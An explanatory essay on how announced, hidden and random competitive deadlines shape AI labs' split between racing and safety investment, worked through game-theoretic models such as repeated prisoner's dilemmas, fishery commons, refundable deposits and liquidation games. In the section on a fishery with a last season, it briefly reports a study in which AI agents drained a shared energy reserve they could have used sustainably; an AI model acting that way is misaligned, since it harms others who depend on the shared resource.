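# How competitive deadlines shape AI developers' safety investment

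## What a competitive deadline is and why safety can be a shared resource

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, have limited computing power, money, staff and time. They use some of these resources to make their systems more capable and release them sooner, and some for safety investment, meaning work that reduces the risk from a system, such as testing it, finding out why it misbehaves and building controls around it. Suppose two labs of about equal strength both want their systems to be safe, and both know that whoever comes first will win customers or investors that the other cannot win later. If that advantage lasts only until a certain point, the two labs face a competitive deadline. Researchers disagree about how such a deadline affects the split between speed and safety, and about whether it matters that the labs know the date.

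A lab must divide its chips between serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes a scenario in which a lab at full speed puts 50 percent of its chips into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. In this scenario, slowing down improves safety even if the safety share stays at 5 percent. A lab that halves its capability research needs about 22 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Its safety researchers keep learning during the extra four months, which Gan estimates reduces the danger at the end by roughly 30 percent. Time is therefore a form of safety investment. Racing means developing or releasing AI faster at the expense of safety investment. Pacing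 means holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match.

### The competitive window and how it ends

The competitive window is the period during which getting ahead of rivals brings an advantage that a lab cannot gain later. There may be no such window. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that latecomers to a market often do better than pioneers, since they can copy the pioneers' research and learn from their mistakes, and that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. If being first brings little advantage, labs gain little from speed, and a deadline should not change what they do.

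Where a window does exist, its end can be announced, hidden or random. Experimental economists have long used these three designs, and Normann and Wallace (2004) compared them in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*. Pairs of students played the same game repeatedly, and each group received different instructions about when it would end.

- **Announced end:** all competitors know the date in advance. One group of students knew that play would stop after 22 rounds. A law that takes effect on 1 January is an end of this kind.
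- **Hidden end:** the date is fixed, but competitors can only form beliefs about it. Another group heard that there would be at least 22 rounds, when the experimenters had in fact settled on 28. A launch date that a rival has set and kept to itself is the everyday case.
- **Random end:** the end arrives by chance, with a probability per period that the competitors know. Two groups played 22 rounds and then went on with a stated probability, one in six for one group and five in six for the other. A breakthrough with a one-in-five chance of arriving in any quarter would be an AI example.

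When a race has the same chance of ending after each round, the expected time remaining stays constant. In the AI race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies play at least five rounds, and after the fifth and every later round the race stops with probability 0.2. The average race lasts nine rounds, but companies still racing at the end of round 12 can expect four more, as many as they could expect at the end of round five. An announced end brings the remaining time down by one round each round, while the time competitors expect before a hidden end depends on their beliefs, which may shift as time passes without news. Real deadlines rarely fit any of these cases exactly, since labs don't know the true probability of a breakthrough.

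Five end dates matter most to AI developers:

- **A rival's launch** ends the chance to be first with a given kind of system.
- **A stock market listing** ends the chance to be first to investors' money; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on 19 November 2026, ahead of the other leading model developers, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*.
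- **A technical milestone**, such as automated AI research, may fix the order of the competitors for good; the 18 months in Gan's scenario are a window of this kind.
- **A law taking effect** ends the period of lighter rules, as New York's RAISE Act for frontier developers will on 1 January 2027.
- **A follower catching up** ends the leader's lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability.

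One event can combine several kinds of end. Anthropic could choose its own listing date, and after it filed its papers, *Anthropic files for its IPO* (Primack, 2026) reported that trading might begin before Thanksgiving. But Anthropic could not choose when investors would lose interest, and a company's chance to raise money can end without an announced date. In *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic's landmark IPO* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), a market strategist describes conditions as far harder than in the summer, and some investors had cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

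The New York law is a much cleaner case. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so developers had nine months' notice. It is less clear how much the date limits developers' options, because California has required developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

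### Safety as a common stock

In economics, a common-pool resource is one that many people draw on, that renews itself over time, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gives fisheries, aquifers and pastures as examples. In a fishery, each crew keeps its whole catch but shares the loss of fish with all the other crews, so each has reason to take more than the group would want. Levhari and Mirman (1980) modeled this problem as a game played over time.

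For AI labs, the stock is the shared safety margin, the distance from a disaster that would hurt every developer. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this margin in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. The frontier, *A*, is the capability of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, *X*, represents the state of safety research and of society's preparations, and it rises at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when *A* is above *X*, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. If *g* is one half per year and the labs start with a margin of one unit, racing uses up the margin in two years, and each year of pausing restores half a unit.

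The risk in such models is a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month accumulates over a year to a probability of about 11 percent, slightly less than 12 because the disaster can happen only once.

A firm that speeds up gets the gain from speed, but its rivals share the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, while a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Gan's version has three labs, and each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, because the other two thirds fall on its rivals.

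The disaster could be something short of the end of the world, such as a scandal that destroyed public trust in AI and wiped out every lab's business. Askell and colleagues mention a milder result, burdensome regulation of the whole industry. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models partial losses with a game in which everyone in a group starts with the same stake and can give up part of it to follow a safety norm. If the number who contribute falls below a threshold, then with some probability everyone loses a fraction of the stake. Say the stake is 1, the contribution is 0.1, and failure carries a 50 percent chance of losing 80 percent. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 0.9. If nobody does, each can expect 0.6. But within any group, a member who doesn't contribute ends up 0.1 ahead of one who does, and contributing only lowers a member's own payoff unless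 it brings the group up to the threshold.

### Where the comparison with a fishery breaks down

The fishery comparison describes the incentives accurately, since each user gains privately, all users share the loss, and the stock recovers if they hold back. It describes the stock itself much less well. Fish regrow from the fish that remain, so depleting a fishery also slows its recovery. Safety knowledge does not disappear when labs race. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been, and that reduction lasts however fast the lab then moves.

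Knowledge can also be shared without anyone having less of it. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) makes the same point about safety in general, saying that any number of people can benefit from it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on aviation safety, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) urges labs to do their safety research together. But if a lab can use its rivals' safety work for free, it has less reason to pay for its own. A lab can therefore harm a shared resource by contributing too little to it, as well as by taking too much, as a fisherman does.

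Leaving a fishery alone helps the fish, but whether a pause in AI development helps as much depends on where the danger comes from. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the danger comes from building more advanced technology, so stopping removes it. Gan also counts the danger of having a powerful system in use, which continues through a pause but falls as safety researchers learn more. If that were the only danger and researchers learned nothing, a pause would only add months of exposure.

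Whether safety is a shared resource depends on who an accident hurts. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse*, a company that developed unsafely may lose everything it has earned, but its rival keeps its own earnings. Safety is not a shared resource in that game, because the company that takes the risk also bears the loss. Actual accidents probably fall between this case and a fully shared loss, with a faulty product hurting mainly its maker and a loss of control over a powerful system hurting everyone. Askell and colleagues stress that "everyone" includes people outside the industry, so the fishery comparison understates the problem. Even if the labs cooperated perfectly to protect their joint profits, they could still spend less on safety than the public would want.

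### How one lab's choice depends on another's

Arguments about deadlines use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own plan. An equilibrium can be bad for every player. In Normann and Wallace's experiment, two students earned 800 each if both cooperated and 350 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 1,000 and the cooperator earned 50. Each student earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single round. In Askell and colleagues' description of AI development, a lab cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development and defects if it does not.

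Repeating the game changes players' incentives, because they can respond in later rounds to what others did earlier. A lab with a trigger strategy holds back as long as its rivals do, and races once one of them races. The harshest version is the grim trigger, which never returns to cooperation. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), people played against robots that followed this strategy. With Normann and Wallace's payoffs, a player who defects against a grim trigger gains 200 immediately and loses 450 in every later round.

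The weight of those later rounds depends on the continuation probability, the chance that the competition goes on for at least one more period. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if that chance is above 4/13, or about 31 percent. When everybody knows that a round is the last, the chance is zero. Players who anticipate this can use backward induction, solving the game from its last period back to its first.

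A Markov strategy depends only on the current state of the game, which in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* consists of the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. A firm using such a strategy may pause because the frontier has moved too far above the threshold, but it will never race to punish a rival for something the rival did last year.

### Five views of what a deadline does

Researchers have built five accounts from these elements. The first holds that a known end date destroys restraint, because nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round and, by backward induction, nobody has a reason to in earlier rounds either. The second holds that an uncertain or hidden end preserves restraint, because a rival might still be around to retaliate. The third puts less weight on what the labs know about the date and holds that how hard they race depends on how near the finish is and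 how large the prize is. The fourth holds that shared danger can stop a race that has no end date. The fifth holds that the leader must use its lead before rivals catch up, either to pull further ahead or to gain time for safety work.

The accounts that rely on retaliation work only if labs remember what their rivals did and respond to it, which Markov labs do not do. Labs also have to see a rival speeding up soon enough to respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities for a while.

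The sharpest disagreement is about shared danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that strikes winner and loser alike does not affect each lab's choice between leading and following, so the labs race however large the catastrophe is. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Both assume a disaster that spares nobody, but they differ on whether a lab that holds back makes the disaster less likely or only leaves a rival to cause it.

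## The view that a known end date destroys restraint

This view rests on the last round, after which no rival can respond to what a lab has done.

### Backward induction, round by round

Some of the students in Normann and Wallace's experiment knew that play would stop after 22 rounds. Suppose that two of these students play each other, and that both are rational and care only about their own earnings. Suppose also that this is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it about the other, knows that the other knows it, and so on without limit. In round 22, defecting earns each of them more whatever the other does, so both defect.

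Both students can foresee this in round 21. Nothing they do now can change what happens in round 22, so they face the same choice as in a single game and defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 20, and so on back to round 1. Each student gets 350 a round, for a total of 7,700, when cooperation would have given them 800 a round, for a total of 17,600. By the same reasoning, they would also defect in every round of a 1,000-round game.

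Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, set out this argument and find its conclusion disturbing, because players in many experiments do cooperate for some time. But the conclusion follows if the argument's assumptions hold. Under those assumptions, two labs that decide each quarter whether to test their models fully, and both know the quarter in which the competition ends, would skip full testing from the start.

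### A fishery with a last season

The prisoner's dilemma allows only two choices and leaves out the state of the shared resource. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models countries that share a fish population and follow Markov strategies, which respond only to the size of the stock. A version of the model with a known last period shows how restraint fades when players can choose any amount. The following worked example, in which drawing on the stock represents racing, is not a published result about AI.

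Two rivals share a stock of fish, *x*. In each period, each rival catches an amount *c* and gets a payoff of ln *c* (the natural logarithm), so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one, and catching nothing is infinitely bad. The rivals value later periods as much as the present, and any fish left after the last period are worthless. The fish do not breed, but breeding at a constant percentage rate would not change the shares the rivals take.

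The solution starts at the end:

1. **One period left.** Each rival wants everything, and they split the stock equally.
2. **Two periods left.** A rival that takes *c* now will get half of the remaining stock, *y*, in the last period, so its total payoff is ln *c* + ln(*y*/2). One more fish now adds 1/*c* to the payoff and costs 1/*y* later. The two balance when *c* = *y*. The other rival reasons in the same way, so each takes a third of the stock and they leave a third.
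3. ***k* periods left.** Each later draw is a fixed fraction of whatever remains, so one fish fewer in the water lowers the payoff in all *k* − 1 later periods, at a total cost of (*k* − 1)/*y*. Setting this equal to 1/*c* gives *y* = (*k* − 1)*c*. The stock is the two draws plus what remains, so *x* = 2*c* + (*k* − 1)*c* = (*k* + 1)*c*. Each rival takes 1/(*k* + 1) of the stock, and together they take 2/(*k* + 1).

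A joint owner managing the stock for both users would count the loss to both from every fish taken, whereas each rival counts only its own loss. The owner's total draw *C* satisfies *x* − *C* = (*k* − 1)*C*, so the owner takes 1/*k* of the stock.

| Periods left (*k*) | Two rivals together, 2/(*k* + 1) | Joint owner, 1/*k* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 20% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

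The joint owner has no rival, yet its take still rises from 10 percent of the stock to all of it by the last period. Much of the increase therefore comes from the known end date. Rivalry adds 8 percentage points to the share taken with ten periods left and 17 with two left, but nothing in the last period, when even a careful owner would use up a stock that is about to become worthless. If a lab cuts its safety work shortly before a known end date, the timing alone does not show that competition caused the cut.

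The amounts taken follow a different pattern from the shares. Starting with 100 units and ten periods, the joint owner takes 10 units every period. The rivals take 18 in the first period, 16 in the second, and less than 2 in the last, because so little remains. After five periods they have left 27 units, while the owner would have left 50. Rivalry therefore causes most of its damage early, when the end still seems far away. A nearer end date makes that early damage worse. If the same 100 units had to last only five periods, the rivals would take 33 in the first.

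Restraint persists here, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. With ten periods left, the two rivals leave 82 percent of the stock, because each expects to get part of what it leaves. More rivals weaken this incentive. For *N* rivals with *k* periods left, the same steps give a total draw of *N*/(*N* + *k* − 1), so five rivals with ten periods left take 36 percent. In *Strategic Exploitation of a Common-Property Resource under Uncertainty*, Antoniadou, Koulovatianos and Mirman (2007) prove that an extra player always raises the total draw in a wider class of such games without an end date.

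The model also allows the stock to regrow at an uncertain rate, much as labs cannot be sure how fast safety research will advance. With logarithmic payoffs, this uncertainty does not change how much players take. Players who are more risk-averse than logarithmic payoffs imply take less when regrowth is uncertain, and less risk-averse players take more.

The Markov assumption rules out retaliation, which favors the pessimistic view. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) studied the same fishery with players who respond to past behavior, and found conditions under which their equilibria are efficient, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that AI agents drained a shared energy reserve even without a deadline, although they could have used it sustainably.

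### What the stock is worth after the end

The rush to 100 percent makes sense only if the leftover stock is worthless after the end date. That may be true for a lab that expects to be bankrupt or bought by then. But a lab that expects to stay in business will still need a margin of safety after its rival launches or a law takes effect, and so will everyone else.

If each rival values the leftover stock at *b* times its logarithm, taking one more fish now reduces the rival's later payoff by (*k* − 1 + *b*)/*y*. The rivals together take 2/(*k* + 1 + *b*) of the stock, while the joint owner takes 1/(*k* + *b*). Valuing the leftover stock has exactly the same effect as adding *b* periods. If *b* is 10, the rivals' share rises from just under 10 percent with ten periods left to 17 percent in the last period, compared with a rise from 18 to 100 percent when the leftover stock has no value.

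The rush has almost gone, but the rivals still take too much. In the last period they take nearly twice the 9 percent that a joint owner would now take. When the leftover stock was worthless, rivalry made no difference in that period. Giving labs a stake in what comes after a deadline therefore addresses the rush better than the rivalry. It also works only if the labs themselves hold that stake, since a rival in this model ignores any value the leftover stock has for other people.

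### Putting off joint work until the deadline

Some safety work is a joint project. A reliable way to detect deception in AI models, for example, would help every lab, whichever one paid for it. In *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, Külpmann (2025) models a team that needs a breakthrough before a fixed date. Nobody knows how much work it will take, and the members cannot see how hard the others are working. When the breakthrough comes, every member immediately gets the same reward. Each member bears the burden of their own effort, which grows with the square of that effort, so working twice as hard for a day is four times the burden.

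The members do too little, because each hopes the others will do the work. They also leave much of it until late. Külpmann explains that as time passes without success, they still want to do roughly the same amount of further work but have less time for it, so they speed up. The simplest case has two members, no discounting, and a constant chance of success per unit of effort. With units chosen so that each member works at a rate of 1 at the deadline, the model's equation gives a rate of 0.25 when two units of time remain and 0.06 when ten remain.

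As in the fishery, part of this rush comes from the deadline itself. Külpmann proves that the best plan for the whole team also ends in a rush. In the two-member case, that plan has each member working at a rate of about 0.1 with ten units of time left, 0.4 with two left, and 2 at the deadline. The team falls short of the best plan by working too little throughout, and a burst of activity near the end is not evidence that it has done so.

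Here, a near deadline speeds up the work that would add to the safety margin, whereas in the fishery it speeds up the use of that margin. How much the late work helps depends on whether safety research can be hurried. In Gan's scenario, much of the benefit of slowing down comes from giving researchers more months to learn, which a crowded final month could not replace.

The result depends on the details of the project. There is no last-minute rush when costs rise only in proportion to effort, as in a model by Bonatti and Hörner, or in a model by Georgiadis in which the reward arrives only at the deadline. Members have a reason to start early if their work makes everyone's later work more likely to succeed. They become even less willing to work if a long run of failures suggests that the problem is harder than they thought.

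### How restraint can survive a known end

Backward induction requires common knowledge that both players are rational. Kreps and colleagues drop this assumption by supposing that one player sees a small chance that the other is following tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

A rational player now has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. Defecting against a partner who has just cooperated would reveal the imitation, and both would then defect until the end. While enough rounds remain, the player does better by continuing to imitate. The partner cooperates too, because both a real tit-for-tat player and an imitator would retaliate against a defection. This cooperation can arise even when both players are rational and know it, as long as one of them isn't sure that the other knows.

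Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit, which depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. With Normann and Wallace's payoffs and a doubt of 10 percent, their formula limits defection to the last 58 rounds, provided the players avoid any equilibrium when another would be better for both. In a game of 1,000 rounds, that leaves more than 900 rounds of cooperation. But two labs that make a decision every quarter during a two-year window play only eight rounds, so the formula doesn't guarantee any cooperation between them. They might still cooperate, because the formula can overstate how long defection lasts. In one case where the opponent is certain to play tit-for-tat, it allows defection in the last ten rounds, but Kreps and colleagues expect it only in the last one. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational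 Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory in the laboratory and found that it predicted behavior well.

The effect of doubt also depends on whether it concerns a rival's strategy or its goals. A lab might suspect that its rival actually prefers mutual restraint to getting ahead. In the version of the model with this doubt about goals, cooperation is possible only if each player has it about the other. If everyone knows that one player would rather exploit a cooperative partner, both defect throughout, whatever anyone suspects about the other player. Even when both have doubts, cooperation is only one of the possible equilibria. A reputation for caring about safety therefore protects restraint less well than a reputation for answering every defection in kind.

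The players may also be unsure about the date. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

Cooperation can also survive a known end date when the last round has more than one equilibrium. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) shows that, under weak conditions, a long enough game with a known end can support almost any average payoff that beats what players could secure on their own. The prisoner's dilemma fails these conditions because a single round has only one equilibrium. Suppose Normann and Wallace's students had a third option, a boycott. If both boycott, each earns 100, and if only one does, both earn nothing. Mutual boycott and mutual defection, which pays 350 each, are then both equilibria.

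In a two-round game, the students can now plan to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second, with a boycott in the second if anyone defects in the first. Following the plan yields 800 + 350 = 1,150, and defecting at once yields 1,000 + 100 = 1,100, so both cooperate in the first round even though they know the second is the last. Labs might have a similar threat if they could stop sharing security warnings with a lab that raced. The threat is weak because carrying it out also hurts the lab that makes it. After a defection, both students would rather skip the boycott and get 350 each, and a student who expects this has no reason to fear the boycott.

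With more than two players, not all of them need to face such a threat at the outset. The argument, which builds on a condition in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995), can start with just one player who can be better or worse off in the last round. The others can use this to control that player's earlier behavior, which can then reward or punish a second player, and so on through the group.

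Benoit and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, go further and argue against focusing on the date itself. They treat every repeated game as a finite game followed by an "end-game", and ask whether the end-game holds a large enough threat to discipline the players. They also show that a game with no final round can unravel. In their example, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who cooperates alone loses 3. The chance of another round starts high but falls toward one half. If defecting alone gives a player 4, patient players can cooperate, but if it gives 5 they never can. For labs, this means looking at what follows the date, such as customers who may leave or regulators who may investigate.

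Labs could also create such a threat themselves. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) adds a neutral intermediary to a game with a known end. After each round, every player may pay in a deposit, which the intermediary returns at the end unless that player was the first to break the agreement. Each player's deposits must add up to at least what the player could gain by defecting in the last round. With Normann and Wallace's payoffs, that gain is 200, so each student could pay in 10 after each of the first 20 rounds. For most of the standard prisoner's dilemmas in the paper, two or three rounds are enough to build up the deposit.

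A defection can be punished without a general collapse. In another of their examples, eight players contribute to a common fund, and after one defects, some of the others keep contributing. This gentler response wastes less but requires larger deposits, because the defector still benefits from the contributions. Labs would face the same choice if one of them started racing, since the safety margin would shrink even faster if all the others raced in reply.

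Salizzoni and colleagues also outline, without a full proof, how deposits would work in a common fishery where catching fish becomes more expensive as the stock shrinks. Without deposits, cooperation unravels backward from the last period. Deposits let the players keep the stock healthy, because the gain from a sudden large catch is limited and the deposits can grow to cover it if the game is long enough.

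Under this mechanism, rivals have to trust the intermediary instead of each other. The intermediary has to observe what each player does and keep to the refund rule. For a fishing fleet, someone could weigh the catch. For AI labs, the intermediary would have to notice that a lab had cut its testing or trained a model in secret. The deposits would also be very large. If being first were worth $50 billion to a lab, it would have to deposit at least that much. A leftover safety margin that labs value has a similar effect without an intermediary, but a lab that uses up the margin loses only its own share of the value, whereas a lab that forfeits a deposit loses the full amount.

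### When using up the resource ends the game

Most of these remedies need a later moment when someone can respond. The Maas game, which Seven (2026) describes in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, has no such moment after a player liquidates, because any liquidation ends the game. Two players share a growing resource, and in each period each chooses to preserve it or liquidate it. If both preserve it, each receives a small income, *r*, and the game continues. If only one liquidates, that player gets 5*g* and the other gets *g*, where *g* is the scale of the resource's current value. If both liquidate, each gets 2*g*.

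Suppose both players expect to liquidate in the next period. Waiting yields this period's income plus twice next period's *g*, discounted for the delay, while liquidating alone now yields five times the current *g*. If liquidating now yields more, each player wants to liquidate first, and a plan to liquidate in period 10 moves to period 9, then 8, and eventually 1. Seven proves that this happens, and that the players liquidate immediately, even without a last period, provided that in the distant future the discounted prize shrinks and the income from preservation becomes negligible compared with the prize.

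In Seven's main example, both players liquidate immediately and receive 5.4 each, however much they value the future. *g* starts at 2.7 and reaches 4.1 in the second period, and the income in the first period is 1, so waiting one period is worth at most 9.2, whereas liquidating alone is worth 13.6. If the players valued each period at 99 percent of the one before, they could preserve the resource for more than 2,400 periods and each secure about 26 billion. That outcome comes from a different solution concept, the "optimin", which rates a plan by the worst that could happen to a player if the other made a profitable change. The outcome is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain by liquidating slightly earlier.

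For AI labs, the closest equivalent to a known end date is a technical milestone that gives the first lab to reach it a permanent lead. The other labs could not retaliate afterward, so a reputation for tit-for-tat would not deter racing, and labs would have reason to race even without an announced date. Deposits could still discourage racing if the intermediary remained able to withhold them from the winner.

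However, the result depends on how fast the prize grows. If it grows more than two and a half times from one period to the next after discounting, a lab gains more by waiting for a shared liquidation than by liquidating alone now. The game also assumes that whoever ends it gets the largest payoff. If using up the safety margin caused a disaster that ruined both labs, neither would gain by using it up first.

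## The view that an uncertain or hidden end preserves restraint

Backward induction requires a known last round. If another round might always follow, a lab that races today risks prompting its rivals to race in later rounds. On this view, labs have more reason to invest in safety if they cannot tell when the competitive window will close.

### How likely another round must be

Suppose two students in Normann and Wallace's experiment both play the grim trigger. A player earns *T* = 1,000 (the temptation) for defecting alone, *R* = 800 (the reward) for mutual cooperation, and *P* = 350 (the punishment) for mutual defection. Let δ be the continuation probability.

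A student who keeps cooperating gets *R* in this round, *R* in the next with probability δ, *R* in the one after that with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). A student who defects now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, for a total of *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating pays at least as well as defecting if

δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (1,000 − 800)/(1,000 − 350) = 200/650 = 4/13, or about 31 percent.

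For losses of 450 a round to outweigh a gain of 200, the students must expect at least 4/9 of a later round on average. Once the 22 guaranteed rounds were over, the group with a one-in-six chance of continuing after each round could expect only 0.2 later rounds, while the group with a five-in-six chance could expect five. In theory, only the second group could sustain cooperation.

The 31 percent threshold assumes that a rival notices a defection within one round. If noticing takes *d* rounds, the defector collects the temptation payoff *d* times, and δᵈ must be at least 4/13. Labs that make decisions every quarter, and need a year to discover that a rival has cut its testing, would need a 74 percent chance that each quarter is followed by another. A bigger temptation also raises the threshold, which would be 95 percent if a lone defector earned 10,000 instead of 1,000.

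Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each student expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is still the best reply. A student who thinks the other is equally likely to always defect or to follow a trigger strategy needs a continuation probability above 31 percent to justify cooperating. Against a constant defector, a student who cooperates first loses 300, getting 50 instead of 350. Against a trigger player, the student gives up 200 now but gains 450 in each later round. Cooperating and defecting have equal expected payoffs when the student expects an average of 10/9 later rounds, which requires a continuation probability of about 53 percent.

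Many real deadlines have a date that is probable but not certain. Suppose a race is sure to last eight rounds and has a 90 percent chance of ending there. If it continues, it has a five in six chance of going on after each further round. In round eight, the players can then expect 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 later rounds. A player who defects gains 200 but loses an expected 270 in those later rounds, so both can keep cooperating even in the round that is probably the last. If the chance of ending in round eight is 95 percent, the expected loss is only 135, and both defect. Because they will defect in round eight anyway, a player who defects in round seven also loses at most 135, so both defect then too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. Cooperation fails once the chance of ending in round eight exceeds about 93 percent. A small chance that the race will continue can therefore preserve restraint,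 provided that a race that does continue is likely to last.

Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, reach a related result for games in which defection becomes less tempting over time. If the continuation probability falls during the game, a single round in the middle can break cooperation, even though the players would cooperate in the first and last rounds.

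A round that tempts players to defect does less harm to cooperation when nobody can predict it. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) describes a result by Baye and Jansen about players who learn how much the future is worth only just before each move. They can defect in the rare rounds when the future is worth little and cooperate in the others, because they have no reason to defect ahead of a round they cannot foresee.

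### How a random end makes the future worth less

The chance that a race will end also gives each lab a reason to hurry, because a benefit that arrives after the end is worth nothing to the lab. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied the same problem for people who do not know how long they will live. Someone with no heirs and no suitable insurance has reason to spend savings early, since money saved for later is useful only if they live to see it.

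In 1975 the economist Ngo Van Long applied this reasoning to a company that fears a government will nationalize its oil field at an unknown date. The company pumps faster at first than it would without that fear, and the field runs dry sooner unless the government takes it first. In the simplest version, the yearly risk of nationalization has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If pumping costs nothing, interest is 4 percent, and a 1 percent rise in price cuts demand by 2 percent, a secure owner pumps at a rate of 8 percent of the remaining oil a year. An owner with a 10 percent yearly risk of losing the field pumps at 28 percent.

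The fear of losing a field also discourages the owner from looking for more oil and drilling new wells, which slows extraction, so the overall effect can go either way. Similarly, a lab that thinks the race could end within months might rush out its current model but not start a data center that takes three years to build.

Kostyunin's *Differential Games with Random Terminal Instants* adds a rival. Two firms extract from the same deposit until one has to stop, at a moment neither can predict. The other then gets a final reward that depends on how much is left. If each firm has a 5 percent chance a year of having to stop and the final reward is zero, each extracts 10 percent of the remaining stock a year. If the remaining firm gives the leftover stock the same weight as ten years of extraction, the rate drops to 6.7 percent. A stake in the leftover stock slows extraction, as it does when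 the end is known.

### The fishery with a random or hidden end

The fishery example from the previous section can show how much a random end speeds up the use of a shared stock. The stock and payoffs are unchanged, and the rivals still cannot punish each other. Let *A* be the expected number of periods left, including the present one.

The earlier derivation still holds if *A* replaces the known number of periods left. A fish left in the water helps a rival only in the later periods that actually take place, and the rival expects *A* − 1 of those. The rivals together therefore take 2/(1 + *A*) of the stock.

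With a continuation probability of 0.9, the rivals always expect ten more periods, so they take 18 percent in every period. They take the same share in the first period when they know the race will last ten periods, but in that case the share then rises. If the end is hidden and the rivals consider every length from 1 to 19 periods equally likely, they also expect ten periods at the start and take 18 percent. After nine periods, the race can last between one and ten more, or 5.5 on average, and they take 31 percent.

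| | Known end after 10 periods | Random end, continuation probability 0.9 | Hidden end, 1 to 19 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share taken in period 1 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Share taken in period 5 | 29% | 18% | 22% |
| Share taken in period 10 | 100% | 18% | 31% |
| Stock left after nine periods | 2% | 16% | 10% |
| Average stock left at the end | 0% | 31% | 19% |

The last row averages over all the dates on which the race might end, including very early ones. This average matters most for safety because the margin is still needed after the window closes. The rivals leave this stock because they might have needed it had the race continued, although in this example they give it no value afterward. A joint owner facing the same random end would take 10 percent a period and leave 47 percent on average, so rivalry still does considerable damage.

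A random end also does not guarantee slow depletion. If the continuation probability is one half, the rivals expect only two periods and take 67 percent of the stock in each. If they knew the end was ten periods away, they would start by taking 18 percent. A lab that expects a breakthrough at any moment may therefore race harder than one that faces a fixed date two years away.

Rivals can also become more patient as time passes without news. Suppose they think the chance of the race ending in each period is equally likely to be 50 percent or 5 percent. They expect the race to last 11 periods on average and take 17 percent. If it is still going after nine periods, the chance is almost certainly 5 percent, so they expect about 20 more periods and take less than 10 percent. Whether a hidden end leads to a late rush therefore depends on what the labs believe. Labs that hear a rumor that a rival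 will launch by the summer grow more tense with each quiet month, while labs waiting for a technical breakthrough that keeps failing to arrive begin to think it is far off.

*Resource Exploitation in a Stochastic Horizon under Two Parametric Interpretations* (2020) covers both patterns with firms that extract a resource until one firm's machinery fails. The hazard rate falls while the machinery is new, stays level in normal operation, and rises as it ages. In *Non-Renewable Resource Extraction Model with Uncertainties*, Ye, Tur and Wu (2025) model a game whose odds of ending change at a moment the players do not know. They also look for conditions under which the plan that is best for the group is an equilibrium, so that no player gains by leaving it.

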